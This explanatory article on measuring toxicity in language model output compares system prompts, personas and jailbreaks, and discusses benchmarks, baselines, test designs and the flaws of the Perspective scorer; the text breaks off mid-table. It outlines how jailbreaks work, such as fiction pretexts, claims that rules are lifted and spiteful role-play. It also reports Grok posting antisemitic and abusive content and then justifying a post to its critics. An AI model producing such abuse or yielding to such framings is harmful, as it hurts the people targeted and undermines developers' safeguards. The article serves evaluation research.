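# How system prompts, personas and jailbreaks change the toxicity of language model output

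## What toxic output is and what is being compared

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what should follow the text it has received. Companies that build chatbots on these models train them to be polite, and by default they mostly are. But the same model can answer the same question civilly or abusively depending on what else is in its input, some of which the person asking may never see.

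*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 complete each of about 1,200 harmless unfinished sentences 25 times. When the opening instructions described the model simply as a helpful assistant, 0.3% of the sentences drew at least one toxic completion. When the instructions waived the usual content rules and asked for rudeness, all of them did. The user's message repeated those instructions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the hidden opening instructions. It also used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the chatbots of late 2026 need their own tests.

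A similar case occurred publicly in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had put some retired instructions back into Grok's input for 16 hours. It singled out instructions not to worry about offending the politically correct, to mirror the tone of the post being answered, and to reply like an engaging human. None of these was an instruction to abuse anyone. In a passage that appears in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI added that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

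That is the company's own account of its failure, and there are other possible causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also just changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Experts she consulted thought Grok's training material, which includes posts from X, probably played a part too.

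### What counts as toxic

Toxicity means rude, disrespectful or hateful language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. An example is "Only an idiot would ask that, so do us all a favour and log off." This definition is close to the one in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, which describes the automatic scoring service used in much of the research. Several other kinds of objectionable output are easy to confuse with toxicity.

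A model can express a stereotype, or agree with one, politely. "Older people are delightful company, but they never really get the hang of new software" contains no rude word, and many readers would stay in the conversation after reading it. The problem is that it generalises about older people. Wang and colleagues therefore measured stereotyping in a separate test, giving models stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups and recording how often they agreed.

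Dangerous instructions are a different kind of harmful output from toxic language. A polite, accurate explanation of how to get through a neighbour's locked door is harmful because of what the reader can do with it, not because of its tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In its account, a request for help with a bomb is covered by a hard rule that no user or developer can override, but a user who asks for a roast (a comic string of insults at their own expense) should generally get one, because the policy against abuse is only a default. So if a trick extracts bomb-making instructions from a model, that doesn't show that the same trick makes the model rude.

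Researchers disagree about whether profanity that insults nobody, such as "That was a bloody good match", counts as toxic. The guidelines of MuTox, a dataset used in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), list profanities as toxic, along with hate speech, pornographic language and bullying. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reserves the word for explicit aggression towards others and treats plain swearing separately. The choice of definition can change the results of persona tests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly switches off the default against swearing. The pirate's output would count as toxic under the MuTox guidelines but could be harmless under the narrower definition.

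Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. It attacks people for protected characteristics such as race or religion, while toxicity includes all kinds of rudeness. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or examine the scoring service, and find that many studies ignore this distinction. They also object to the standard definition of toxicity because it assumes that toxic language drives people away. But in one experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, and on Twitter, toxic conversations had larger reply trees than civil ones.

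*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) argues that harm arises from a situation, whereas detection systems usually label an isolated string of words. This problem is acute with chatbots, because a system that labels only the words cannot distinguish a roast that someone asked for from the same text sent unasked to a stranger. Researchers also use inconsistent terms, labelling what is effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" or "abusive".

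So a toxicity figure measures whatever the study's scorer counts as toxic, whether the scorer is a classifier, another language model or a panel of people. Comparing two conditions within one study, with the same scorer, only partly solves this problem, because a framing can change exactly the feature that the scorer misjudges, as with the pirate's swearing.

### What a chat model receives

The input to a chatbot's model is usually much longer than what the user typed. In OpenAI's format, it is a list of messages, each labelled by the application with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's earlier replies. Researchers mostly use "system prompt" to mean the kind of instructions found in system and developer messages, which come from the developer or deployer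 (the organisation that makes the model available to the public) and apply to the whole conversation. The user prompt is the message the user sends.

Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that any other instructions exist. A developer can also insert assistant messages that the model never wrote, so that the model continues a conversation that did not take place. In very long ChatGPT conversations, the software drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part. On X, the input also includes the thread in which somebody tags Grok. According to xAI, the faulty instructions led Grok to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread.

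When instructions conflict, OpenAI intends its own to outrank the developer's, and the developer's to outrank the user's. It trains its models toward this ordering but concedes that its released models do not yet fully live up to the document. A system prompt is far easier to change than a model. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) on the day of the Grok incident that new instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

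How a model responds depends on its training. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. An instruction-tuned model is trained further, often with human ratings of its replies, to follow instructions and decline some of them. A reply that declines is called a refusal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes refused the more offensive test sentences in *DecodingTrust*, citing OpenAI's content policy. Refusals are not fully predictable. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT declined a request in one trial and answered it abusively in another.

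Refusals are usually polite, so they lower average toxicity. A framing can raise the average by making the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, or by making its answers harsher. Either effect can occur without the other. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigning personas made some models refuse less and others refuse more, while personas with negative traits, such as "a nasty person", significantly raised toxicity.

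### Instructions, personas and jailbreaks

Researchers have tried three main ways of changing the text around a request. They can put an instruction in the system prompt, such as to reply bluntly and sarcastically. They can assign a persona, an identity or character for the model to adopt, which may be a famous boxer, "a bad person" or a personality trait. Or they can write a jailbreak into the user's message. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model produce something it has been trained or instructed to refuse, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction or by claiming that the rules no longer apply.

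These categories overlap because a system prompt is defined by where it is placed, a persona by its kind of content, and a jailbreak by its purpose, so one text can be all three. Wang and colleagues wrote 33 system prompts to draw out toxic language, and one group of them uses role-play, for example by having the model imitate a different chatbot with a spiteful character. Each prompt in that group is a system prompt, a persona and a jailbreak. Telling a model to speak as "a good person", by contrast, is only a persona.

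A request for abuse is a jailbreak only if it gets around a model's safeguards. In March 2026, users of X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments, and it produced racist abuse, as Harris (2026) reported for Sky News in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. If a model grants a plain request, the episode is evidence about the model's defaults.

This overlap makes experiments harder to interpret. If a prompt assigns a character and also tells that character to swear at people, and toxicity rises, an experimenter cannot tell from that test alone how much of the rise came from the character.

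### From accidental to requested toxicity

The first worry was that models would produce abuse nobody had asked for. Researchers found that base models, which learn from huge quantities of web text, could do this. RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 unfinished sentences published in 2020, became the usual test for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reran the older kind of test on GPT-2, an early base model, and found that 4.2% of its outputs crossed the toxicity threshold even though the prompts were not toxic.

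Instruction tuning appeared to have largely stopped models from completing harmless sentences with toxic text. In *DecodingTrust*, between 26% and 31% of the harmless sentences led to at least one toxic completion from the GPT-3 base models, compared with 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and 0.3% for GPT-4. These are shares of sentences, so they can't be compared with GPT-2's 4.2%, which is a share of outputs. About a third of the sentences chosen to provoke toxic text still led to a toxic completion from the tuned models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that toxic prompts still lead to toxic replies across a range of models.

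From 2023, research shifted to how tuned models behave when their instructions change. Deshpande and colleagues reported that a persona could increase ChatGPT's toxicity up to sixfold, and Wang and colleagues got toxic completions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 99% and 100% of harmless sentences. The second result shows that a model can be very civil by default and still comply almost every time it is told to be offensive. It doesn't show that the training backfired, even though the rates are far higher than those of the base models on the same material, because the base models were not told to be offensive.

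### The steps of a measurement

Nearly every study of the subject goes through the same sequence. The *DecodingTrust* comparison for GPT-4 can serve as the illustration.

1. Choose the test prompts, the requests or unfinished sentences that the model will receive under every condition. Wang and colleagues took about 1,200 harmless sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and ran a second set of 1,200 that the dataset flags as especially provocative.
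2. Write the framing, and settle on a baseline without it. Their baseline was the helpful-assistant line, and the framing was the set of instructions that waived the rules and asked for rudeness.
3. Draw several samples for each test prompt, because a model's output normally varies from one run to the next. They drew 25, which makes some 30,000 completions of the harmless sentences under each condition.
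4. Score every sample. They used Perspective, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
5. Turn the scores into a rate. They counted a sentence as toxic if any of its 25 completions scored 0.5 or more.
6. Compare the rate under the framing with the rate at baseline: all of the harmless sentences, against roughly four in 1,200.

A different choice at any step would have changed the result, sometimes greatly. For instance, taking the worst of 25 completions is a sensible way to find out what a model can produce. But a person who asks once gets one reply, and the chance that it is toxic may be much lower than the worst-of-25 rate.

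### Who is affected

Toxic output first harms users, particularly those who did not ask for it and do not know that a system prompt is shaping the replies. When a user does ask for abuse, it harms other people. In March 2026, Grok posts mocked the football disasters at Hillsborough and Heysel, and Liverpool FC made formal complaints, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026). Other posts insulted Islam and Hinduism. When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that the post was not hate speech under UK law, which concerns protected characteristics. This legal question does not affect how toxicity is measured, since abuse of the dead and their supporters is toxic whether or not it breaks a law.

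Deshpande and colleagues warn that output written in a persona may also defame the real person whom the model impersonates. One of their examples is a tirade against the European Union in the voice of Steve Jobs.

Companies that deploy models also face risks from toxic output. xAI had to suspend Grok's replies in July 2025 and apologise. After the football posts, the British government called the material "sickening and irresponsible". LBC reported that if the regulator Ofcom found X in breach of the Online Safety Act, X could be fined up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million and, in the most extreme case, a court could order the site blocked.

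## Choosing the test prompts and the baseline

A test prompt needs to draw abusive answers some of the time under the baseline condition, so that a hostile system prompt has room to raise the rate and a protective one has room to lower it. Researchers have mostly used two tasks. In one, the model completes a sentence from its opening words. In the other, it has to say something about a named group, such as nurses or Muslims, which lets researchers measure who receives the abuse as well as how much there is. The tasks overlap because a sentence opening can name a group.

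### RealToxicityPrompts

Most work on sentence completion starts from the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The team took sentences from the OpenWebText Corpus, a large collection of English text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Only about 2% of its documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. To get more, the team scored the sentences first and took 25,000 from each of four equal score bands between 0 and 1. They then cut every sentence in half, kept the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately. The prompts average about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the prompts, 21,744 count as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

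Cutting the sentences in half affects what "non-toxic" means here. Half of the original sentences scored at least 0.5, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts did, because the toxicity was usually in only one half of the sentence. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, more than a third, are openings of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. A model that accurately predicts how these sentences continue is more likely to produce toxic text than it would be with harmless text picked at random.

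Gehman and colleagues then had five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue each prompt 25 times. For 1,225 prompts, each model produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9. These prompts form the "challenging" subset, from which *DecodingTrust* took its provocative sentences. Many prompts in the subset were toxic themselves, while others looked innocent but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

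The subset is still in use. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) tests a detoxification method on 1,199 of its prompts, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) drops the rest of the collection because models already produce little toxicity on it. That makes sense for a study of detoxification, which needs some toxicity to remove. For a study of framing, prompts that produce almost no toxicity at baseline are more useful because they make a rise easiest to see.

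### Selecting and grading with one scorer

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective scores to select the sentences for RealToxicityPrompts, and most studies also use Perspective to score model outputs. An error in its scoring can therefore affect both the choice of prompts and the measured toxicity of the outputs. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as a man saying that he is gay, and of text in African American English. If Perspective made that error when they built the collection, the upper toxicity bands contain too many such sentences. A model's continuation of such a sentence will tend to stay on the subject, and the same error then raises the continuation's score. The challenging subset went through another round of selection, which kept only prompts for which the models' outputs received very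 high Perspective scores.

Errors in the toxicity score matter less when measuring how much a framing changes the output, because an error that adds equally to both conditions cancels out. But a model given a minority-group persona may mention that identity more often, and so raise the score without being any ruder.

The selection also goes out of date. Perspective's owners retrain it, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the whole collection in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the top band, which originally held 25,000 sentences, kept only 5,228. Many researchers still sort prompts by the 2020 scores but grade outputs with the current version. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when one version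 scores everything, especially on toxic prompts.

Rescoring prompts and outputs together, and reporting the date, solves the second problem but not the first. To address the first problem, an experimenter can select prompts with one scorer and grade outputs with another, or have people read a sample of the prompts.

### Why fragments suit chat models poorly

Half a sentence is a natural input for a base model. A chat model may finish the sentence, but it may also respond with a question about what the user wants or a comment on the fragment's language. In those cases, a low toxicity score may reflect only that the model did not complete the sentence.

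Experimenters usually get around this by adding an instruction. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tell the model to complete the fragment in about 150 words and remind it to follow the system prompt. The reminder is a reasonable way to get a usable answer, but it may also strengthen the effect being studied, and a real user would be unlikely to write it.

Other researchers have stopped using fragments as prompts. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) argues that the standard sets suit models like GPT-2 and GPT-3, and replaces them with 150 new prompts in ten categories, written with GPT-4o. But it scores each prompt and reply as one text, so a rude prompt can raise the toxicity score even when the reply is polite.

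### Later collections

The main collection of openings about groups is BOLD, by Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021). It has 23,679 openings from English Wikipedia, six to nine words long, about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A typical one is "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". Before scoring, they replaced people's names and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with placeholders so that the scorer could not react to the name itself, which is an easy but partial remedy for the bias described above. Fewer than 0.5% of the texts in their experiments were toxic, even though they used base models with no safety training. BOLD can therefore be used to detect a framing that makes a model abusive about ordinary subjects, but toxicity starts too low to leave much room for measuring an improvement. Its coverage is also uneven, with only 12 prompts about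 Hinduism.

ToxiGen, a collection of about 274,000 statements that GPT-3 wrote about 13 minority groups, gives very different results. Many of the statements are hateful without containing a slur. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen and found that between 34% and 40% of replies from four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models were toxic. The studies used different models and scorers, so the gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone. Still, toxicity about groups evidently depends a great deal on whether the prompt is an encyclopaedia sentence or an insult. A third option is to ask the model to say something about the group, as Deshpande and colleagues did with ChatGPT.

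PolygloToxicityPrompts extends testing beyond English, with 25,000 prompts in each of 17 languages. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used the same four bands but split whole documents in half rather than single sentences, so the prompts average about 400 tokens. Toxic text was scarce in nine of the languages, partly because one source had already removed pages containing listed swear words. They filled the gap with machine translations, which make up 16.8% of the total. The prompts drew more toxicity from multilingual models than a translated sample of real chatbot conversations did. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training protects models better against what users type than against toxic web text. If so, prompts taken from web text overstate the toxicity users would meet. They also acknowledge that their prompts may not represent real use.

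Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, instead searched more than a million real conversations between the public and 25 chatbots, and kept 6,571 opening messages whose replies a hate-speech classifier had flagged. They then gave these messages to five open models, scored the replies with Perspective, and kept the 2,546 messages that drew the highest scores. These messages are worded more naturally than half a sentence from a web page. But the selection is again circular, now with models as well as a scorer, because Luong and colleagues went on to rank those five models against others on the same messages. Llama 2's smallest chat model, which was used to select the prompts, scored 23 out of 100 for toxicity, while the two larger Llama 2 chat models, which were not, scored about 18. Either the selection or the difference in model size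 may explain the gap.

Another drawback of the set for studying framing is that it mixes plain requests with jailbreaks that users had invented, so an experimenter cannot tell from its overall score how much the jailbreaks contributed. ToxicChat, an older collection of real conversations, is more useful here. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), human annotators labelled toxicity and jailbreak attempts separately, so an experimenter can sort the messages. Some of the conversations have no chatbot reply, so ToxicChat works better as a source of prompts than as a record of behaviour.

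In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from several chatbots, 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations contained a toxic reply, depending on the detector, and 6.8% to 9.7% contained toxic text from the user. The share of toxic conversations was 3% to 4% on Perplexity and 11% to 13% on Grok. People may ask the two chatbots for different things, so a controlled comparison of the models would send both the same messages.

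Luong and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation, and acknowledge that this leaves longer exchanges untested. *Useless but Safe?*, a 2026 benchmark that measures safety and usefulness rather than toxicity, has a design that would suit such exchanges. It compares a single suspicious-looking question, the same question with a harmless purpose stated, a longer conversation in which the user explains that purpose, and one in which the user pushes back without explaining anything. The last condition separates the effect of more turns from the effect of the user's explanation. A toxicity test could similarly compare a user who becomes steadily ruder with one who keeps talking without becoming ruder.

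### Choosing the baseline

The baseline decides what a measured change is a change from. There are four common choices.

- **No system prompt.** The comparison then captures everything the framing adds, including the effect of having any system prompt at all. Some chat software inserts a default system prompt when the experimenter leaves it blank, so it's worth checking the full text that reaches the model.
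- **"You are a helpful assistant."** Wang and colleagues used a line of this kind. It holds constant the presence of a system prompt and isolates what the prompt says. It is not quite neutral, since it assigns a role and asks for helpfulness, which could make a model readier to grant an unpleasant request.
- **A neutral persona**, such as "an ordinary person". This isolates the particular character from the act of playing one. If "an ordinary person" and "a boxer" raise toxicity equally, boxing has nothing to do with it.
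- **Many paraphrases of a neutral instruction.** These show how much the output moves when only the wording changes. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used 30 such controls alongside a condition with no persona.

Comparing neutral paraphrases shows how much toxicity varies with wording alone. If the paraphrases differ by three percentage points, a two-point increase under a persona is not evidence that the persona had an effect. A study of personas should probably also run two baselines, one with no persona and one with a dull persona, because the second adds little work.

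A protective instruction can lower toxicity, so it is not a neutral baseline, though a deployed product may well contain one. On the challenging prompts, the instruction-tuned models that Kini and colleagues tested had an average toxicity score of 17.7% under neutral system prompts and 13.5% under prompts that forbade toxic output. Using the second figure as the baseline would add about four percentage points to the apparent effect of any hostile prompt.

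The placement of the framing also has to stay constant. Luz de Araujo and Roth put the persona in the system prompt for the three models that accepted one, and at the start of the user's message for the other four. This was the practical solution, but differences between the two groups of models could come partly from placement.

### Separating the system prompt from the request

*DecodingTrust* changed the system prompt and the user's message together. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other still. A factorial design does this by testing every combination. A small version has three system prompts and three kinds of user prompt:

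| System prompt | Neutral request | Negative request | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | The model's default behaviour | Does it grant a plain request for abuse? | Does the jailbreak work unaided? |
| **Hostile** | Does it abuse someone who asked for nothing of the kind? | Do the two add up, or more than add up? | The worst case |
| **Protective** | Does it refuse harmless requests? | Does the developer's rule outweigh the user's wish? | Does the rule survive the jailbreak? |

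The subject should be the same in every column of a row. If the neutral prompt is a request to say something about accountants, the negative prompt should be a request to say something nasty about accountants, and the jailbreak should be that same nasty request with a pretext added. The difference between the last two columns is then the effect of the pretext alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of replies are toxic when the system prompt and the request are both neutral. A hostile system prompt alone raises this to 20%, a negative request alone raises it to 10%, and the two together raise it to 70%. If the separate effects simply added up, the combined rate would be 29% (1 + 19 + 9). The other 41 points are the interaction, which appears only when both are present. A study that tested only the neutral pair and the hostile-negative pair would find a rise of 69 points but could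 not separate the effects of the system prompt, the request and their interaction.

Interactions are hard to measure when toxicity is already near the top of the scale. If two framings each produce 90% toxic replies alone, the combination can't exceed 100%, so a small increase doesn't show that one weakens the other. Writing several versions of each prompt also helps, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Kini and colleagues wrote three neutral, six hostile and five protective system prompts, which is close to the left-hand side of this table, but they did not vary the kind of request. With five wordings per system prompt, 100 subjects and ten samples of each, the full design needs 45,000 replies.

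Researchers leave out neutral requests more often than any other type of test prompt. Kini and colleagues used only challenging prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether a hostile system prompt makes a model abusive towards somebody who writes politely, as a user who doesn't know what the system prompt contains might do. Neutral requests also help to distinguish a change in tone from a drop in refusals. Models seldom refuse to say something about accountants, for example, so a rise in toxicity on neutral requests mostly reflects harsher answers.

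### Decoding settings, versions and dates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and decoding settings control how the software picks one. The most important setting is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is about 1,000 times as likely at 0.1. At 0, called "greedy" decoding, the software always picks the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software picks only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability.

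Rare abusive replies mostly disappear at low temperatures, yet studies vary widely in the temperature they use. *Test-Time Detoxification* used 0.1, Jain and colleagues used 0.7, and the recent GPT-2 replication in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* used 1.0, while Luz de Araujo and Roth decoded greedily. Three samples at 0.1 may be nearly identical, so their worst score isn't comparable to the worst of 25 at a higher temperature. Jain and colleagues tested only one configuration and expect others to give different toxicity levels. For a study of framing, the most informative temperature is one close to the deployed product's.

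Output length also affects toxicity scores. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) had GPT-2 continue BOLD prompts about men and women. The texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those about men after 10 new tokens, and 1.4 times as toxic after 50. Short output can also make a model look safe. Jain and colleagues suspect that this explains the low score of one small model, whose replies averaged 96 characters against 524 for GPT-3.5. A hostile persona that makes a model write longer replies could raise its score in the same way, so studies should report average length with the toxicity figures for each condition.

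A toxicity result applies to a specific version of a model, accessed in a specific way. Jain and colleagues name the exact release of GPT-3.5 they tested and state that they had switched off the hosting service's safety settings. The same model in a public chatbot might have input and output filters, so testing it there would measure the effects of the filters too. The test date also matters, even when the version number stays the same, because the operator can rewrite a hidden system prompt overnight, as xAI did with Grok.

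## Scoring a text for toxicity

A framing study can produce tens of thousands of replies, far more than people can read at a reasonable cost, so most researchers score them with software. For the past decade they have usually used Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026, but much of the published evidence on toxic output relies on its scores, and its most popular open alternative copies its definition of toxicity.

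### How Perspective produces a score

Toxicity scoring starts with people rating online comments. For one public dataset, Jigsaw showed each comment to between 3 and 10 people from a pool of almost 9,000, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. A classifier is then trained to predict the share of raters who found a comment toxic, which is 0.7 if 7 out of 10 did.

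*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trains the classifier. It first learns what online writing looks like by filling in short gaps in text, half of it from general web pages and half from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trains it to predict human labels from the text alone, using 38 million labelled records that are heavily skewed towards English. The classifier processes text as individual bytes instead of whole words, which makes it harder to disguise an insult with a misspelling or an emoji.

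Besides toxicity, Perspective API can give a text separate scores for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. These could help with the swearing pirate, whose replies should score high for profanity and low for insult. But researchers mostly keep only the toxicity score, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw defines each attribute in a single sentence without explaining how the attributes relate to one another. The public definition of toxicity also requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the raters' instructions let them label a comment toxic for either reason.

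The classifier scores a reply without the rest of the conversation, so the score cannot reflect whether the user asked for a roast. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation does not mention. Many chatbot replies are longer, so a persona's reply that is civil for a paragraph and then abusive could score as harmless. Splitting long replies and scoring each piece avoids the limit, but it gives longer replies more chances of a high score.

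### What a score of 0.5 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive a comment as having a given attribute, such as toxicity. A toxicity score of 0.5 may mean that the classifier predicts half of readers would see the comment as toxic, or that its prediction is uncertain.

A score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that a text is more certain to be toxic, not that the toxicity is more severe, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) stress in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A mild insult that almost everyone would recognise can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers would miss. Many studies use the 0.5 threshold from RealToxicityPrompts to classify a text as toxic, but others use 0.7. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers often don't report which threshold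 they used.

The chance that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the set being scored. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the score on a set of comments of which half were toxic. Very few chatbots produce that much toxic text by default. In a half-toxic set, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of a model's replies are toxic (odds of 1 to 49) and the classifier is otherwise just as accurate, multiplying the two odds gives 7 to 147, so a reply with a score of 0.7 has about a 4.5% chance of being toxic. If a hostile system prompt then makes half of the replies toxic, that chance rises to 70%.

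At the same threshold, the flagged texts can be mostly false alarms at baseline and mostly real abuse under a hostile framing. False alarms inflate a low baseline rate by a far larger proportion than a high rate, so the relative increase looks smaller than it is.

### Where the scores go wrong

Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, says its toxicity model scores a text by how similar it is to comments that people have called toxic. A text can resemble those comments without being rude. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that most comments in Perspective's training set that named a race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the classifier learned to associate the identity term itself with toxicity.

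Dialect causes a similar error. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All the classifiers marked tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported the same kind of bias that year.

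Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much this distorts measurements of model output. They had a base model continue tweets in African-American English and tweets in the English typical of white Americans, 25 times each. Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic for 72% of the African-American English tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters who read 100 continuations for each dialect gave them almost the same average toxicity ratings, 0.11 and 0.10. The two measures differ, since the human figures are averages and Perspective's count tweets with at least one toxic continuation, and 100 continuations per dialect are too few to rule out a modest gap. Still, the human ratings give little support to the 13-point difference Perspective found.

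The same team tested whether Perspective's scores still match human ratings once a model has become less toxic. They detoxified the model in several ways, including by removing high-scoring text from its training data and by filtering its output. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. The methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered the human ratings, in much the same order, so the scores were a fair guide to which method worked better. They were a poor guide to individual texts after strong detoxification, when most of the continuations that Perspective marked as likely toxic were false positives. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

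Like those detoxified models, a modern chat model under a neutral system prompt produces very little toxic output. If a researcher reports a baseline of 1% using only Perspective's scores, most of that 1% may be harmless text that was wrongly flagged. Some of these errors come from cutting off output after a fixed number of tokens, which Welbl and colleagues warn can turn a harmless word into a rude one.

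Scores also differ between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that German text scored consistently higher than text in any other language. This was true of randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries as well as Twitter conversations, where German users might actually be ruder. Hindi text can score too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive word scored 0.97 in English and its Hindi equivalent scored 0.10. If a persona scored higher in German than in Hindi, that would therefore be very weak evidence that it was more toxic in German. Comparing each score with a baseline in the same language would be safer.

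Perspective tends to miss hatred that contains no hateful words. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically overlooks hate that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise, and that it detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. They also cite a study of political incivility in congressional tweets, where Perspective's F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag with the share of deserving texts that get one, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the shortfall is because incivility is not the same as toxicity. In a persona study, Perspective can miss a persona that is politely bigoted, or one that flatters a group while stereotyping it.

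Jigsaw's retraining has corrected some mistakes. The opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, scored 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in 2023. A sentence that began by explaining that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11. But retraining also means that old and new scores cannot be compared. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard that was then about six months old. The proportion of toxic output changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its text was the same. The average worst-case score of a detoxification method published a few months earlier fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The team found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

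### The end of the service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no direct help with migration. It says Jigsaw is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check an old score by requesting it again, or to score a new model on the same scale as an old one.

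Much research depends on Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to measure online discussion. Another 83 tested it as a classifier, and 18 were critiques. When a developer filters training data with Perspective and a researcher then grades the resulting model with it, the researcher can't tell from the scores what the filter wrongly removed.

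Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users must fetch from the original datasets. Researchers can run a new scorer on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for new model output, so anyone who needs Perspective scores to compare new replies has to get them before the service closes.

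They also set out ten requirements for a replacement. Five are technical:

- a fixed version that researchers can cite
- a stated definition, with its limits
- the ability to take context into account
- scores that reflect how far people agree
- separate testing in each language

The other five requirements concern governance. The tool should be independent of vendors and of the systems it evaluates, and outsiders should be able to inspect its weights, training data and labelling rules. Affected communities should help define toxicity, independent auditors should publish their findings, and several institutions should fund the service so that it can continue if one withdraws. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets even the first two technical requirements at once.

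### Choosing another scorer

The main alternatives label different things, and some of them are as liable to unannounced changes as Perspective was.

| Scorer | What it labels | Openness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detoxify**, an open classifier | Toxicity, as Jigsaw's raters labelled it | Anyone can download it | Fixed once downloaded |
| **OpenAI's moderation service** | Thirteen set categories of content | Closed but free to use | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
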